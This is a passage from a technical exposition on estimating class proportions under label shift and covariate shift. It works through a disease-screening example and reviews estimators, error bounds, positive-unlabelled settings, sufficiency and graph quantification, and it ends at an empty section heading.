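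Maximum likelihood never produces a share below 0 or above 1, but the maximum may lie at one of these limits. Tasche gives a condition for two classes. Let R(x) be the density of the features x among the ill divided by their density among the healthy. The slope of the average log-likelihood at the share s is

average over the target of (R(x) − 1) / (1 + s · (R(x) − 1)).

This slope never rises as s increases. The maximum therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when the slope is positive at s = 0 and negative at s = 1, which means that

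average of R(x) > 1 and average of 1/R(x) > 1.

For the screening test, R is 8 for a positive result and 2/9 for a negative one. If 45% of results are positive, the two averages are about 3.7 and 2.5, so the condition holds. For this test, it holds whenever the proportion of positive results is above 10% and below 80%. Outside that range, adjusted count gives an impossible value, and maximum likelihood gives 0 or 1.

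### Which estimators are Fisher consistent

Fisher consistency, which means getting exactly the right answer from the whole population, is always defined relative to a family of possible targets. Here the family is all targets that differ from a given source by label shift.

Adjusted count is Fisher consistent for this family whenever t and f differ, because the formula solves an equation that is then exactly true. Maximum likelihood is too. At the true share s, the expression 1 + s · (R(x) − 1) equals Q(x) / P(x given healthy), so the slope becomes the average over the target of

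[P(x given ill) − P(x given healthy)] / Q(x).

To average over the target, we multiply by Q(x) and sum over x. This gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the likelihood peaks at the true share. Tasche proves that maximum likelihood still recovers the true share under a somewhat broader kind of shift, while adjusted count can fail to.

An estimator that repeatedly adjusts a classifier can fail to be Fisher consistent. CDE-Iterate, which Xue and Weiss proposed in 2009, counts the predicted positives, adjusts the classifier's threshold as if their share were the true class share, and repeats. It resembles EM but uses yes/no decisions instead of posteriors. Tasche proves that it converges and shows by a counterexample that the limit can be wrong under label shift. In the screening example, the initial count is 45%. The adjusted threshold still separates positive from negative results, so the next count is also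 45% and the procedure stops.

Xue and Weiss, and later Karpov and colleagues, had found that CDE-Iterate performed at least as well as adjusted count in experiments. These results don't contradict Tasche's counterexample, but they give no reason to expect CDE-Iterate to find the right answer on other data sets, even with a larger sample.

### How similar classes magnify errors

With finite samples, adjusted count divides every error in the observed proportion by t − f. If the source rates are known exactly and the target sample has n members, the variance of the estimate is

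proportion positive × proportion negative / [n · (t − f)²],

in line with the large-sample formula that Tasche derives for estimators of this type.

If the ministry tests 1,000 people, the proportion of positives has a margin of error of 3.1 points, and dividing by 0.70 gives a margin of 4.4 points for the share of ill people. Now suppose a poor test is positive for 50% of the ill and 40% of the healthy. If half the population is ill, 45% will again test positive, but the margin for the share of ill people is now 31 points. The ministry would have to test 49 times as many people to reduce it to 4.4.

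Errors in the source rates are magnified too. If the hospital study included 100 ill and 400 healthy people, the uncertainty in t and f would give the estimate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, even if the ministry tested the entire district.

One remedy is to choose the classifier's threshold to maximise t − f. Forman considered this, and in 2014 Friedman proposed a version that counts a person as positive whenever their features are more common inside the class than outside it. Tasche compares Friedman's method with two other estimators in an example where the source share is 15% and a single feature is normally distributed in each class, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart. Maximum likelihood has the smallest large-sample variance at every target share, as theory requires. A method that averages the source posteriors and then corrects the average is nearly as good when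 the target share is close to 15%, but much worse than Friedman's when the target share is above 80%. The comparison treats the source distribution as known, which favours maximum likelihood, because in practice maximum likelihood depends on posteriors that are hard to estimate.

With more than two classes, some shares can be much less certain than others. Suppose a classifier has this confusion matrix:

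| Predicted class | True class: strain A | True class: strain B | True class: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Strain B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Healthy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The share of healthy people is easy to estimate, because the classifier predicts "healthy" for 90% of them and only 10% of the others. For the two strains, subtracting the second row from the first gives

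predicted A − predicted B = 0.10 · (share of A − share of B).

If the true shares are 30% A, 20% B and 50% healthy, the classifier will predict A for 25.5% of the population and B for 24.5%. If sampling error shifts each of these by one point, to 26.5% and 23.5%, the estimated shares of A and B become 40% and 10%, which are each off by ten points.

Kimura warns that inverting an estimated confusion matrix amplifies small fluctuations, particularly when there are many classes and at most a few hundred examples of each. He instead proposes a Bayesian model whose prior assumes that similar classes, such as car and bus, tend to have similar shares and similar patterns of misclassification. He proves that the prior's influence fades as the samples grow, provided the true confusion matrix is invertible. In small samples, however, the prior may largely determine how the estimate divides the combined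 share of similar classes, because the classifier is likely to confuse them.

### Error bounds

Lecestre proves an error bound for maximum likelihood and for a related class of robust estimators. With k classes, n independent target observations and exactly known components, the sum of the absolute errors in the class shares is, with high probability, at most of the order of

√[k · log(n/k) / n].

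The constant factor in the bound depends on how well separated the classes are. Lecestre measures this by the smallest distance between any mixture of some of the classes and any mixture of the rest. For a yes/no test and two classes, this distance is again t − f. If the components are estimated, the bound has another term for their inaccuracy, which more target data cannot reduce. When the components come from a classifier's posteriors, this term grows with the largest ratio of a target share to the corresponding source share, so the most difficult case is a class that is rare in the source and common in the target.

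The bound also covers a target in which a fraction λ of observations comes from none of the known classes. This adds λ under the square root, whatever the extra observations look like. Lecestre calls the estimators robust because their performance barely worsens while λ is small compared with k · log(n/k) / n. With two classes and 10,000 observations, that expression is about 0.0017, so even 1% contamination is several times too large, and the tolerance shrinks as the sample grows. But the bound is pessimistic for a simple test because it has to cover every kind of feature. If people from none of the known classes replaced 1% of the population in the screening example, the estimate would change by at most 0.8 points.

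An upper bound on one method's error does not show whether another method could do better. *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem* (Maity, Sun and Banerjee, 2020) studies *minimax rates*, which describe how fast the worst-case error of the best possible method shrinks as the samples grow. The paper is about classification in the target, and estimating the class shares is an intermediate step. It finds that inverting the confusion matrix and then using a reweighted classifier achieves the best possible rate.

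In their analysis, the squared error from the class shares is of the order of 1/n_P or 1/n_Q, whichever is larger, where n_P is the number of labelled source examples and n_Q the number of unlabelled target examples. The other source of error is the shape of the class-conditional distributions, and its square shrinks only as

n_P^(−2α/(2α + d)),

where d is the number of features and α, which is at most 1, measures how smooth the distributions are. With ten features and α = 1, the exponent is −1/6. To halve this error, one would need 4,096 times as many labelled examples, compared with four times as many examples of both kinds for the class shares. Under label shift, then, estimating class shares can be far easier than classifying individuals. These rates ignore constant factors, however, and a small t − f still makes the error large at any realistic sample size.

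### The bias when a class changes

The bounds describe errors that mostly come from limited data. If label shift is false, there is also a bias that no amount of data removes. Let t′ and f′ be the test's true and false positive rates in the target, while t and f are still the source rates. The proportion of positives in the target is t′ · s + f′ · (1 − s). Substituting this into the adjusted count formula gives

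estimate = s + [(t′ − t) · s + (f′ − f) · (1 − s)] / (t − f).

The second term, the bias, is the weighted sum of the changes in the two rates, divided by the same gap that magnifies sampling errors. Each change is weighted by the size of the class it affects.

Suppose the district's ill people have milder cases and the test detects only 70% of them, while the false positive rate is still 10%. If half the district is ill, 40% will test positive (0.70 · 0.50 + 0.10 · 0.50). The ministry will calculate (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 43%. The formula gives the same error, −0.10 · 0.50 / 0.70, or about −7 points.

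When few people are ill, the false positive rate matters more. If 5% are ill and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 15%, the estimate is 11.8%, more than twice the true share. With the same 5% ill, the ten-point fall in the true positive rate would cause an error of only 0.7 points.

Correcting the count can also increase the error. Suppose one third of the district is ill and the test detects 70% of them. Then 30% of the district tests positive, which is 3.3 points too low, but the corrected estimate is 28.6%, which is 4.8 points too low. The ministry would estimate 50% for both the district with the harmless infection, where the true share is 9%, and the district with the new strain, where it is 89%.

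With several classes, let C and C′ be the classifier's confusion matrices in the source and the target, and let q be the true class priors in the target. The estimate of q is C⁻¹ · C′ · q, so its bias is C⁻¹ · (C′ − C) · q. If C is nearly singular, even a slight change in the classes' feature distributions can produce a large bias.

### When a class has no labelled examples

Label shift determines the class shares only if every class's feature distribution is known, and often one isn't. In *positive-unlabelled data*, researchers have confirmed members of one class and an unlabelled group that mixes both classes. For example, medical records may identify people with a diagnosis, while those without one include both healthy people and undiagnosed patients. The same problem arises when the target contains a class absent from the source.

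Let H be the known component, G the unknown one and κ the share of the known class, so that

Q(x) = κ · H(x) + (1 − κ) · G(x).

Neither the known class's share κ nor the unknown class's distribution G is known. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (Sanderson and Scott, 2013) shows that if one value of κ fits, any smaller value fits equally well, because one can move some of the known class's members into the unknown class and change G accordingly. Since κ · H(x) can't exceed Q(x) at any x, the largest possible κ is the smallest ratio Q(x)/H(x) over all x that occur in the known class.

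As an illustration, take the test with strong, faint and no reactions, and suppose that the only labelled examples are healthy people. One third of them react faintly and two thirds not at all. The table shows two of the many ways to explain the target:

| Reaction | Healthy (known) | Whole target | The ill, if 60% are healthy | The ill, if 30% are healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0% | 25% | 62.5% | 35.7% |
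| Faint | 33.3% | 35% | 37.5% | 35.7% |
| None | 66.7% | 40% | 0% | 28.6% |

The share of healthy people can be anything from 0 to 60%. It can't be higher, because healthy people never react and only 60% of people have no reaction.

The usual way to restore uniqueness is to assume *irreducibility*, which means that the unknown class is not itself a mixture containing some of the known component. The known component's true share is then the largest possible one. This assumption excludes the last column of the table, because one could still remove healthy-looking people from that "ill" group until everyone left had a reaction. An *anchor set* is a set of features that occur in the known class but never in the unknown one, such as the absence of a reaction here. Its existence is a simpler condition that guarantees irreducibility. Irreducibility can also hold without an anchor set. For two bell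 curves of equal width and different centres, the density of one relative to the other falls towards zero far out in the tail but never reaches it. A sample contains very few observations there, so estimation is difficult.

With more than two classes, Sanderson and Scott require every class to be irreducible relative to all mixtures of the others. They can then estimate the share of each known class separately and assign the remainder to the unknown class. They consider the condition reasonable for many tasks. In handwriting recognition, for example, every digit has some specimens so clear that nobody could take them for another digit.

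The original screening test doesn't meet the condition, because every result that healthy people get also occurs among the ill, 20% of whom test negative. Suppose the ministry knew only how the test behaves in healthy people. The smallest ratio is 0.55/0.90, so it would conclude that 61% of the district is healthy and 39% ill, instead of 50% each. When irreducibility fails, the method always overestimates the share of the known class. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes the condition as the choice of a "canonical form" that makes the two components as different as possible. This choice gives a unique number, but that number is the actual class share only if the classes really are that different.

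Labelled examples of the ill would remove the error, because we could then calculate that 0.20/0.90, or two ninths, of the ill component could be attributed to the healthy class. Dividing the apparent 39% by the remaining seven ninths gives 50%. This illustrates Sanderson and Scott's result that two labelled classes need only be different, not irreducible.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) replaces the irreducibility assumption with knowledge of the known class's highest posterior within some set of features. Multiplying this posterior by the smallest ratio in the set gives the class share. In the screening example, 82% of those who test negative in the target are healthy, so the healthy share is 0.82 · 0.61 = 0.50. But the 82% is a property of the target that would have to be known beforehand.

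If the source also includes an unlabelled sample of its whole population, knowing the source's class share is enough. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2026), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, obtain the missing component by subtraction. For example, if 24% of the source test positive, 20% are ill and the test detects 80% of the ill, then the false positive rate must be (0.24 − 0.16)/0.80, or 10%. Label shift then gives 50% for the target, as before. If the source share were wrongly taken to be 10%, the target estimate would be 44%. Like the other bounds under label shift, their error bound has the distance between the two classes in the denominator. In their experiments they don't know the source share, so they estimate it with a method that still needs an assumption such as irreducibility.

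Sometimes only part of a class is missing from the source. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses bird photographs in which the source has no waterbirds on water. It assumes label shift separately for each background. On land, both kinds of bird have labelled examples, so the usual estimators apply. On water, only landbirds do, and the class shares are uniquely determined only if there is an anchor set, meaning a kind of picture that occurs among landbirds on water but never among waterbirds on water. The paper's formal identification result instead treats the missing group's share of the target as known when that share is above zero. This may be acceptable for classifying photographs, but it doesn't help with estimating the share itself.

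Irreducibility is hard to check because it concerns a component that nobody has observed. In *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) therefore use a different assumption. They consider several unlabelled populations that contain the same classes in different proportions, and assume that each class has a pair of features that are independent within it. Suppose that the populations are districts, and that fever and cough are independent among the ill and also among the healthy. In a district with both ill and healthy people, the two symptoms are correlated because both are more common among the ill. Subtracting a suitable multiple of one district's feature distribution from another's, and rescaling the result, removes the correlation. If both symptoms differ in frequency between the classes, this happens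 only when a single class is left. Once both classes have been isolated, their shares in each district can be calculated, but other information is needed to tell which class is the ill one. Unlike irreducibility, independence can be checked on further data from the same districts, at least for the components that the method finds. It is still a strong assumption, because the two symptoms will also be correlated among the ill if severe cases tend to bring both.

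## Assuming that class probabilities given the features stay the same

Under covariate shift, people with the same features have the same probability of belonging to each class in both populations. Only the mix of features can change:

Q(Y given X) = P(Y given X) for all features X that occur in the target.

This assumption is most plausible when the features cause the class, or when the features alone decide who enters the target. Suppose a clinic selects patients from the source population by their test results, taking a larger share of those who tested positive. Two thirds of its positive patients will be ill, as in the source, because the clinic selected only on the result. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, give the example of two social media platforms. A given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either one, but the platforms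 attract different posts.

The share of class i in the target is the average of the target posteriors, which covariate shift lets us replace with the source posteriors:

Q(class i) = sum over all x of Q(x) · P(class i given x).

In the screening example, the source posteriors of 2/3 and 1/19 give a share of 0.45 · 2/3 + 0.55 · 1/19, or 0.33, compared with 0.50 under label shift. Both answers come with a complete joint distribution:

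| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Ill, negative | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| All positive results | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All ill people | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Both target columns match the 45% rate of positive tests exactly, but they differ in quantities the ministry can't observe. If covariate shift holds, 91% of the ill and 22% of the healthy test positive in the target, compared with 80% and 10% in the source. If label shift holds, 89% of those who test positive in the target are ill, compared with 67% in the source.

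The covariate shift assumption determines the class shares for any number of classes and does not require linear independence. The support condition has to hold only for the features, because equal posteriors then guarantee that it also holds for features and labels jointly.

The assumption gives an estimate even when the features carry no information about the class. If the test were positive for half of the ill and half of the healthy, label shift would leave the share of ill people undetermined. Under covariate shift, everyone would keep the source posterior of 20%, so the estimate would be 20% whatever the test results in the target. With a weak test, the estimate therefore stays close to the source share and depends almost entirely on the assumption.

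Averaging posteriors is also less sensitive to sampling error. Adjusted count divides an error in the proportion of positives by 0.70, while averaging posteriors multiplies it by 0.61, the difference between the two posteriors. With 1,000 people tested, the margin of error from the target sample is 4.4 points for adjusted count and 1.9 for averaging posteriors. The smaller margin is no reason to prefer 33% to 50%, because it is calculated by assuming that class probabilities given the features stay the same.

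### Averaging posteriors and reweighting labelled cases

There are two standard ways to turn the formula into an estimate. *Posterior averaging* trains a model on the source to predict the probability of each class, applies it to the n members of the target sample, and takes the mean:

estimated share of class i = (1/n) · sum over the target sample of the predicted probability of class i.

Machine learning researchers call this *probabilistic classify and count*, and survey statisticians call it *imputation*.

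*Importance reweighting* uses the source labels directly. It counts each labelled source case w(x) = q(x)/p(x) times, so that the source sample comes to have the target's mix of features:

estimated share of class i = (1/m) · sum of w(x) over the source cases in class i,

where m is the size of the whole source sample. In the screening example, the weight is 1.875 for a positive result and 0.55/0.76, or about 0.72, for a negative one. The share of ill people is then 0.16 · 1.875 + 0.04 · 0.72, which is again 0.33.

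With many features, estimating two densities and dividing one by the other is hard. The usual alternative, described by Kim, Kern and colleagues in *Universal adaptability* (2022), is to pool equal numbers of source and target cases and train a model to predict which population each case came from. If e(x) is the predicted probability that a case with features x came from the source, its weight is (1 − e(x))/e(x). In such a pool, 45 of every 69 positive results would come from the target and 24 from the source, so a positive result would have a weight of 45/24, or 1.875.

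Tasche suggests using the reweighted estimate to cross-check the average of the posteriors. This can reveal a badly fitted model, but not a failure of the covariate shift assumption. Both methods compute the same number from P and Q(X), so both would give 33% even in the district with the harmless infection, where only 9% are ill.

### What posterior averaging needs

Predicted probabilities are *calibrated* in a population if, among the people who receive any given value, the proportion who belong to the class equals that value. For example, 70% of those with a predicted probability of 0.7 must be ill. Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that if the probabilities are calibrated in the target, their average equals the class share, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The proof groups people by their predicted probability.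 In each group, the probabilities add up to the number of class members, so they also do across the whole population.

However, the labels available for calibration come from the source. If 20% of people in the source are ill, predicting a 20% probability of illness for everyone is perfectly calibrated there. The average prediction in the target would also be 20%, although the true share under covariate shift is 33%.

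Under covariate shift there is an exact expression for the error. Let g(x) be the predicted probability of illness and let Y be 1 for an ill person and 0 for a healthy one. Then

estimated share − true share = source average of w(X) · (g(X) − Y).

The prediction errors must therefore cancel after the source is reweighted to match the target's mix of features, not just across the source as a whole. For the constant prediction of 20%, the right-hand side is 0.20 − 0.33, or −13 percentage points.

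Kim and colleagues build on this connection with *multicalibration*, a technique from research on algorithmic fairness originally meant to protect subgroups from systematically wrong predictions. Their algorithm searches a chosen family of weightings of the source cases for one under which the predictions are biased, corrects the predictions, and repeats until it finds no more. If the family contains the true weights, the predictions work for the target even though the algorithm used no target data. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) adds that under covariate shift such predictions also stay multicalibrated in the target to some extent.

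In one test, Kim and colleagues estimated the share of American adults who died within 15 years of a health survey. The source survey covered 20,050 people, 27.7% of whom died in that period. The target survey covered 19,738 people with a different composition, and the true share was 17.6%. Both percentages came from death records.

| Method | Error in the target, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Report the source share | 10.1 |
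| Reweight the source cases | 2.4 |
| Average a random forest's predictions | 1.1 |
| Average the multicalibrated predictions | 0.5 |

The random forest, a standard prediction model, did well overall but poorly for some groups. It estimated mortality among people aged 18 to 24 at about 8%, when the true figure was 2%. Multicalibration cut this error from 6.0 percentage points to 1.8, while the reweighted estimate for this group was almost exactly right. A target made up mostly of young adults would have reversed the ranking in the table.

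One can estimate the error from the labelled source cases and subtract it from the average instead of retraining the model. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023) covers this correction for models that are biased because they favour simple solutions or because researchers selected them from several candidates. The correction needs the weights w(x), so it combines the two estimators.

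### What happens where the source has few cases

A good estimate requires the target's features to be reasonably common in the source, not just possible. Suppose only 10 of the 500 people in a hospital study test positive, but 45% of the target population does. The posterior after a positive result is then estimated from ten people. If the estimate is about two thirds, its margin of error is 29 points, which adds 13 points of uncertainty to the class share. Reweighting doesn't avoid the problem, because each of the ten people receives a weight of 22.5.

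With many features, a model will produce a posterior even in regions with almost no source cases. It extrapolates from other regions, and the result can be badly biased where most of the target data lies. Amos Storkey pointed this out in 2009. Importance weights make the problem easier to notice, since a few very large weights are a warning sign.

Kim and colleagues tested this on opinion surveys, estimating the share of people who had voted in the 2014 midterm elections. They used 31,319 online interviews as the source and constructed targets that differed from it by increasing amounts. Reweighting estimates stayed nearly unbiased but varied widely. Capping the weights reduced the variation but brought back some bias when the populations were very different. Multicalibration did well when its family of weightings matched the shift, but had considerable errors otherwise.

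### Why dropping features can break the assumption

Whether covariate shift holds depends on the set of features. It can hold for all the recorded features but fail once someone drops some of them, sorts them into bins or replaces them with a classifier's output.

Suppose the laboratory grades each positive result as high or low. In the source, 7/8 of the people with a high reading are ill, and so are 1/4 of those with a low reading. There are twice as many high readings as low ones, so two thirds of all positives are ill, as before. Now take two districts where covariate shift holds for the graded results:

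| Result | Share of the source | Posterior of illness, everywhere | Share of district A | Share of district B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 7/8 | 5% | 40% |
| Low | 8% | 1/4 | 40% | 5% |
| Negative | 76% | 1/19 | 55% | 55% |
| All ill people | 20% | | 17% | 39% |

A ministry that received only "positive" and "negative" results would estimate 33% for both districts, because it would wrongly assume that two thirds of positives are ill, as in the source. The actual share of positives who are ill is 32% in district A and 81% in district B, because most positives are low readings in A and high readings in B.

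Label shift does not have this weakness. In the source, 70% of the ill have high readings and 10% have low ones, so 80% test positive. If the 70% and 10% are the same in the target, the 80% must be too. Moreo states the general rule that if each class keeps its distribution of features, it also keeps its distribution of anything computed from them. This is why adjusted count can reduce thousands of features to a predicted label and still give the right class shares.

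*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that a similar approach generally fails under covariate shift. This approach would use a classifier's yes/no predictions, measure what proportion of each predicted group is ill in the source, and apply these two proportions to the target. Tasche calls covariate shift "a fragile notion".

### Sufficiency

Let T be any transformation of the features, such as a classifier's output or a shorter list of symptoms. T(X) is *sufficient* for X with respect to a class if it preserves the source posterior:

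P(class given T(X) = T(x)) = P(class given X = x)

for all x, except perhaps for a set of features with probability zero in the source. A sufficient transformation may merge two feature values only if they have the same posterior. Merging high and low readings isn't sufficient, because it replaces posteriors of 7/8 and 1/4 with 2/3.

Tasche's theorem concerns all targets that satisfy covariate shift for the full features and whose features occur in the source. Covariate shift also holds for T(X) in all of these targets if and only if T(X) is sufficient.

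One direction is easy, because the target posterior given T(X) is an average of the posteriors at the feature values that T merges. If those posteriors are equal, the average does not depend on how common each value is in the target.

To prove the other direction, Tasche takes any subset of feature values and uses the source population restricted to that subset as the target. Restricting a population by its features does not change the posteriors, so this target satisfies covariate shift for the full features. If T preserves covariate shift, averaging the posteriors given T(X) must give the correct class share in the subset. This must hold for every subset, however small, so the posteriors given T(X) must equal those given X. With graded results, this fails for the subset of people with high readings, where 7/8 are ill but the posterior given the merged results is 2/3.

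The theorem corrects a 2019 remark by Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath that covariate shift generally still holds after a change of representation only if one can recover the original features from the new ones. Sufficiency is enough, and it is a weaker condition than recoverability. The source posterior is sufficient, so a single number can replace thousands of features. So can any score that always rises with the posterior, because calibration on source data can convert the score back into a probability. But a real classifier's score is only an approximation, and if it gives the same value to people with different posteriors, calibration on source data cannot separate them.

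A yes/no prediction is sufficient only if the posterior takes at most two values. The original screening test meets this condition when the test result is the only feature. If the features include a continuous measurement related to the class, such as temperature, the posterior normally takes infinitely many values, so no yes/no prediction is sufficient.

An insufficient transformation can still work for a particular target. If a district had 30% high and 15% low readings, the ratio would be two to one, as in the source, and the merged results would correctly give 33%. Tasche shows that the posteriors given T(X) carry over to a given target exactly when, within each group that T merges, the weight w(X) and the class are independent in the source. Checking this condition requires estimating w(X) from the full features, which may be as hard as estimating the full-feature posteriors, the step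 the transformation was supposed to avoid.

### An example with two normal distributions

Tasche illustrates the problem with a single continuous feature. In the source, 30% of people belong to the positive class. The feature is normally distributed in both classes with variance 1, and its mean is 1.5 in the positive class and 0 in the negative class. The posterior is then a smooth curve,

P(positive given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.97 − 1.5x)),

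which passes one half at x = 1.31. The target's feature distribution is a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and variance 1.47, the same variance as in the source as a whole. Averaging the posterior over this distribution gives the true class share under covariate shift, which is about 76%.

Now replace the feature with a yes/no prediction that is positive above some threshold, and apply the source proportions to the two groups:

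| Threshold | Positive class above it, in the source | Positive class below it, in the source | Target above the threshold | Estimated class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 59% | 11% | 93% | 56% |
| 1.31 | 72% | 17% | 84% | 63% |
| 1.70 | 80% | 21% | 75% | 65% |
| 2.50 | 92% | 27% | 50% | 59% |

Even the best threshold gives an estimate of 65%, which is 11 points too low. An extremely high or low threshold puts nearly everybody in one group, so the estimate returns to the source share of 30%. The threshold of 1.31 makes the fewest classification errors in the source, but its estimate is off by 13 points.

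All the estimates are too low for the same reason. Target members above a threshold tend to lie further above it than source members do, and those below it tend to lie closer to it. Because the posterior rises with x, both target groups contain a higher proportion of positives than the corresponding source groups.

Combining many thresholds can recover information that a single threshold loses. Tasche proposes adapting *probing*, which trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for false positives and false negatives. Each classifier predicts "ill" when the posterior exceeds its cut-off. With cut-offs at 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, 66 of the 99 classifiers would label a person with a posterior of 2/3 as ill, so the number of "ill" predictions approximates the posterior as a percentage. In the screening example, 5 classifiers label someone who tests negative as ill, and the estimated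 share of ill people is 0.45 · 0.66 + 0.55 · 0.05, or about 32%. Tasche noted in 2022 that nobody had yet thoroughly tested probing as a way to estimate class shares.

### Estimating class shares in part of a network

*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2026) adapts methods designed for label shift to a setting where covariate shift is a more natural assumption. The data are graphs, such as a social network in which people are nodes and friendships are links. The labelled people come from the whole network, and the goal is to estimate what share of people in one neighbourhood holds each opinion. Choosing people by their position in the network doesn't change anyone's opinion, so covariate shift holds if the features include that position.

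The label shift assumption fails here. For example, in a cluster of friends who mostly hold opinion A, the few who hold opinion B have many friends who hold A, so a classifier that uses the links makes uncertain predictions about them. Elsewhere in the network, it classifies most supporters of B correctly and with high confidence. A method that assumes equally confident predictions for B's supporters in the cluster will estimate that B has hardly any supporters there.

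Damke and Hüllermeier solve this by giving more weight to labelled nodes near the target. Under covariate shift, the distribution of features within a class changes by the factor

q(x given class i) / p(x given class i) = w(x) · P(class i) / Q(class i).

The unknown share Q(class i) is the same for every member of the class, so it cancels in a weighted average within the class. The weighted labelled nodes therefore show how the classifier behaves on each class in the target, and the usual label shift methods then apply. In the screening example, the weights change the true and false positive rates from 0.80 and 0.10 to 0.912 and 0.224. Adjusted count then gives (0.45 − 0.224)/(0.912 − 0.224) ≈ 33%, which is the covariate shift answer.

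They applied these weights to adjusted count in 2025. The 2026 study applies them to KDEy, which compares the whole distribution of the classifier's predicted probabilities with a mixture of one smoothed distribution per class. The study estimates w(x) from the graph, by how likely a short random walk is to connect a labelled node with the target nodes. A setting λ blends these weights with a constant, so that distant nodes still get some weight unless λ is 1.

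In their experiments, Damke and Hüllermeier used three networks of scientific papers linked by citations and two of Amazon products that customers often bought together. They split each network at random ten times, with 5% of the nodes for training the classifier, 15% for the labelled sample and 80% for drawing targets. For each network, they trained 100 classifiers of each of four types. They drew targets of 100 nodes in three ways: by fixing the class shares, by random walks from a starting node, and by taking the nodes closest to a starting node.

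The following errors are averages per class, in percentage points, for targets drawn by random walks. The classifier is a *graph convolutional network*, which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours.

| Network | Posterior averaging | Adjusted count with predicted probabilities | KDEy | Weighted KDEy (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML (papers) | 5.4 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| PubMed (papers) | 5.7 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
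| Amazon Photos | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Amazon Computers | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

On the fifth network, CiteSeer, weighting reduced KDEy's error from 4.9 to 4.3 points. Weighted KDEy has the best average rank, and Damke and Hüllermeier conclude that it outperforms the other methods. But the weights improve the results less than switching from adjusted count to KDEy, both of which assume label shift. On PubMed, plain posterior averaging is much more accurate than every other method, also with the two other classifiers that use the links.

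Tasche's theorem may explain why posterior averaging, the textbook method for covariate shift, isn't always the most accurate method. Covariate shift holds for nodes together with their positions, but a classifier reduces each node to a few probabilities, which are unlikely to be sufficient. The weights restore some of the lost information about position. Consistent with this, posterior averaging had an error of 12.6 points on CoraML with a classifier that ignores the links, compared with 5.4 with the graph convolutional network, though the first classifier is also less accurate in general. The experiments don't include the simplest use of the weights, which is to reweight the source labels and count them. With exact weights, this would give the same class shares as the more elaborate methods.

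The weights can also increase the error when they leave too few labelled nodes. CiteSeer consists of many disconnected pieces, and a random walk can't leave the piece it starts in. In Damke and Hüllermeier's 2025 experiments, random-walk weights without a minimum raised the error of adjusted count on CiteSeer from 11.6 to 21.5 points for the classifier that ignores links. Setting λ to 0.9 in the later study largely prevents this, but the weights are then no longer estimates of q(x)/p(x) alone. This introduces some bias in return for using more of the labelled data.

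## What unlabelled data can reveal about which assumption holds

The ministry now has two estimates for its district, 50% under label shift and 33% under covariate shift, and wants to use the data to choose between them. Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift, but they can never rule out covariate shift as long as all the target's features also occur in the source.

Any posteriors are consistent with the observed features, so the source posteriors are too. If 90% of the district tested positive, the share of ill people would be 0.90 · 2/3 + 0.10 · 1/19, or 61%. If nobody tested positive, it would be 1/19, or about 5%. Features that never occur in the source don't contradict the assumption either, but the source has no posterior for them, so the class shares can't be determined.

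Label shift is more restrictive because it requires the target's feature distribution to be a mixture of the source's class-conditional distributions. In the screening example, this limits the share of positive results to between 10% and 80%, so the observed 45% is consistent with label shift, but 90% would not be.

Tasche wrote in 2023 that it is impossible to distinguish the two assumptions "solely on the basis of data". This is true when the target's features fit the mixture that label shift requires, because they also fit covariate shift. When they don't fit the mixture, label shift is ruled out, but this is no evidence for covariate shift, because both assumptions may be false. We could conclude that covariate shift holds only if we knew that one of the two must hold, a setting that Garg and colleagues consider.

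Both assumptions can also be true at once. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the case where the features determine the label with certainty. With two classes whose shares have changed, both assumptions can hold only in this case. If ill and healthy people can have the same features, label shift changes the odds of illness for people with those features (from 2:1 to 8:1 after a positive screening result), but under covariate shift those odds stay the same. When the features determine the label, the two assumptions give the same class shares.

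### A contradiction that a yes/no result hides

A target can respect the limits for each feature value and still contradict label shift. Suppose the screening test shows a line when it is positive, and the line can be dark or pale:

| Result | Ill people, source | Healthy people, source | Range allowed by label shift | Target | Share of ill people this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark line | 50% | 5% | 5–50% | 20% | 33% |
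| Pale line | 30% | 5% | 5–30% | 25% | 80% |
| No line | 20% | 90% | 20–90% | 55% | 50% |

All three target figures lie within their ranges, but no single share of ill people produces all of them. A third of the population would have to be ill to explain the dark lines, and four fifths to explain the pale ones. A ministry that recorded only "positive" and "negative" would see 45% positive results, estimate that 50% of the population is ill, and not notice the inconsistency.

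A distribution over m feature values has m − 1 free numbers, while a mixture of k known classes has only k − 1. If the class distributions are linearly independent, label shift therefore imposes m − k equations on the target, in addition to the limits. With two results and two classes, or with a classifier that predicts one of k labels, m equals k and only the limits remain. Solving for the class shares with an invertible confusion matrix then always gives numbers that fit the predictions exactly and add up to 1, so the only possible sign of a problem is a negative share.

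### Checks and tests on real samples

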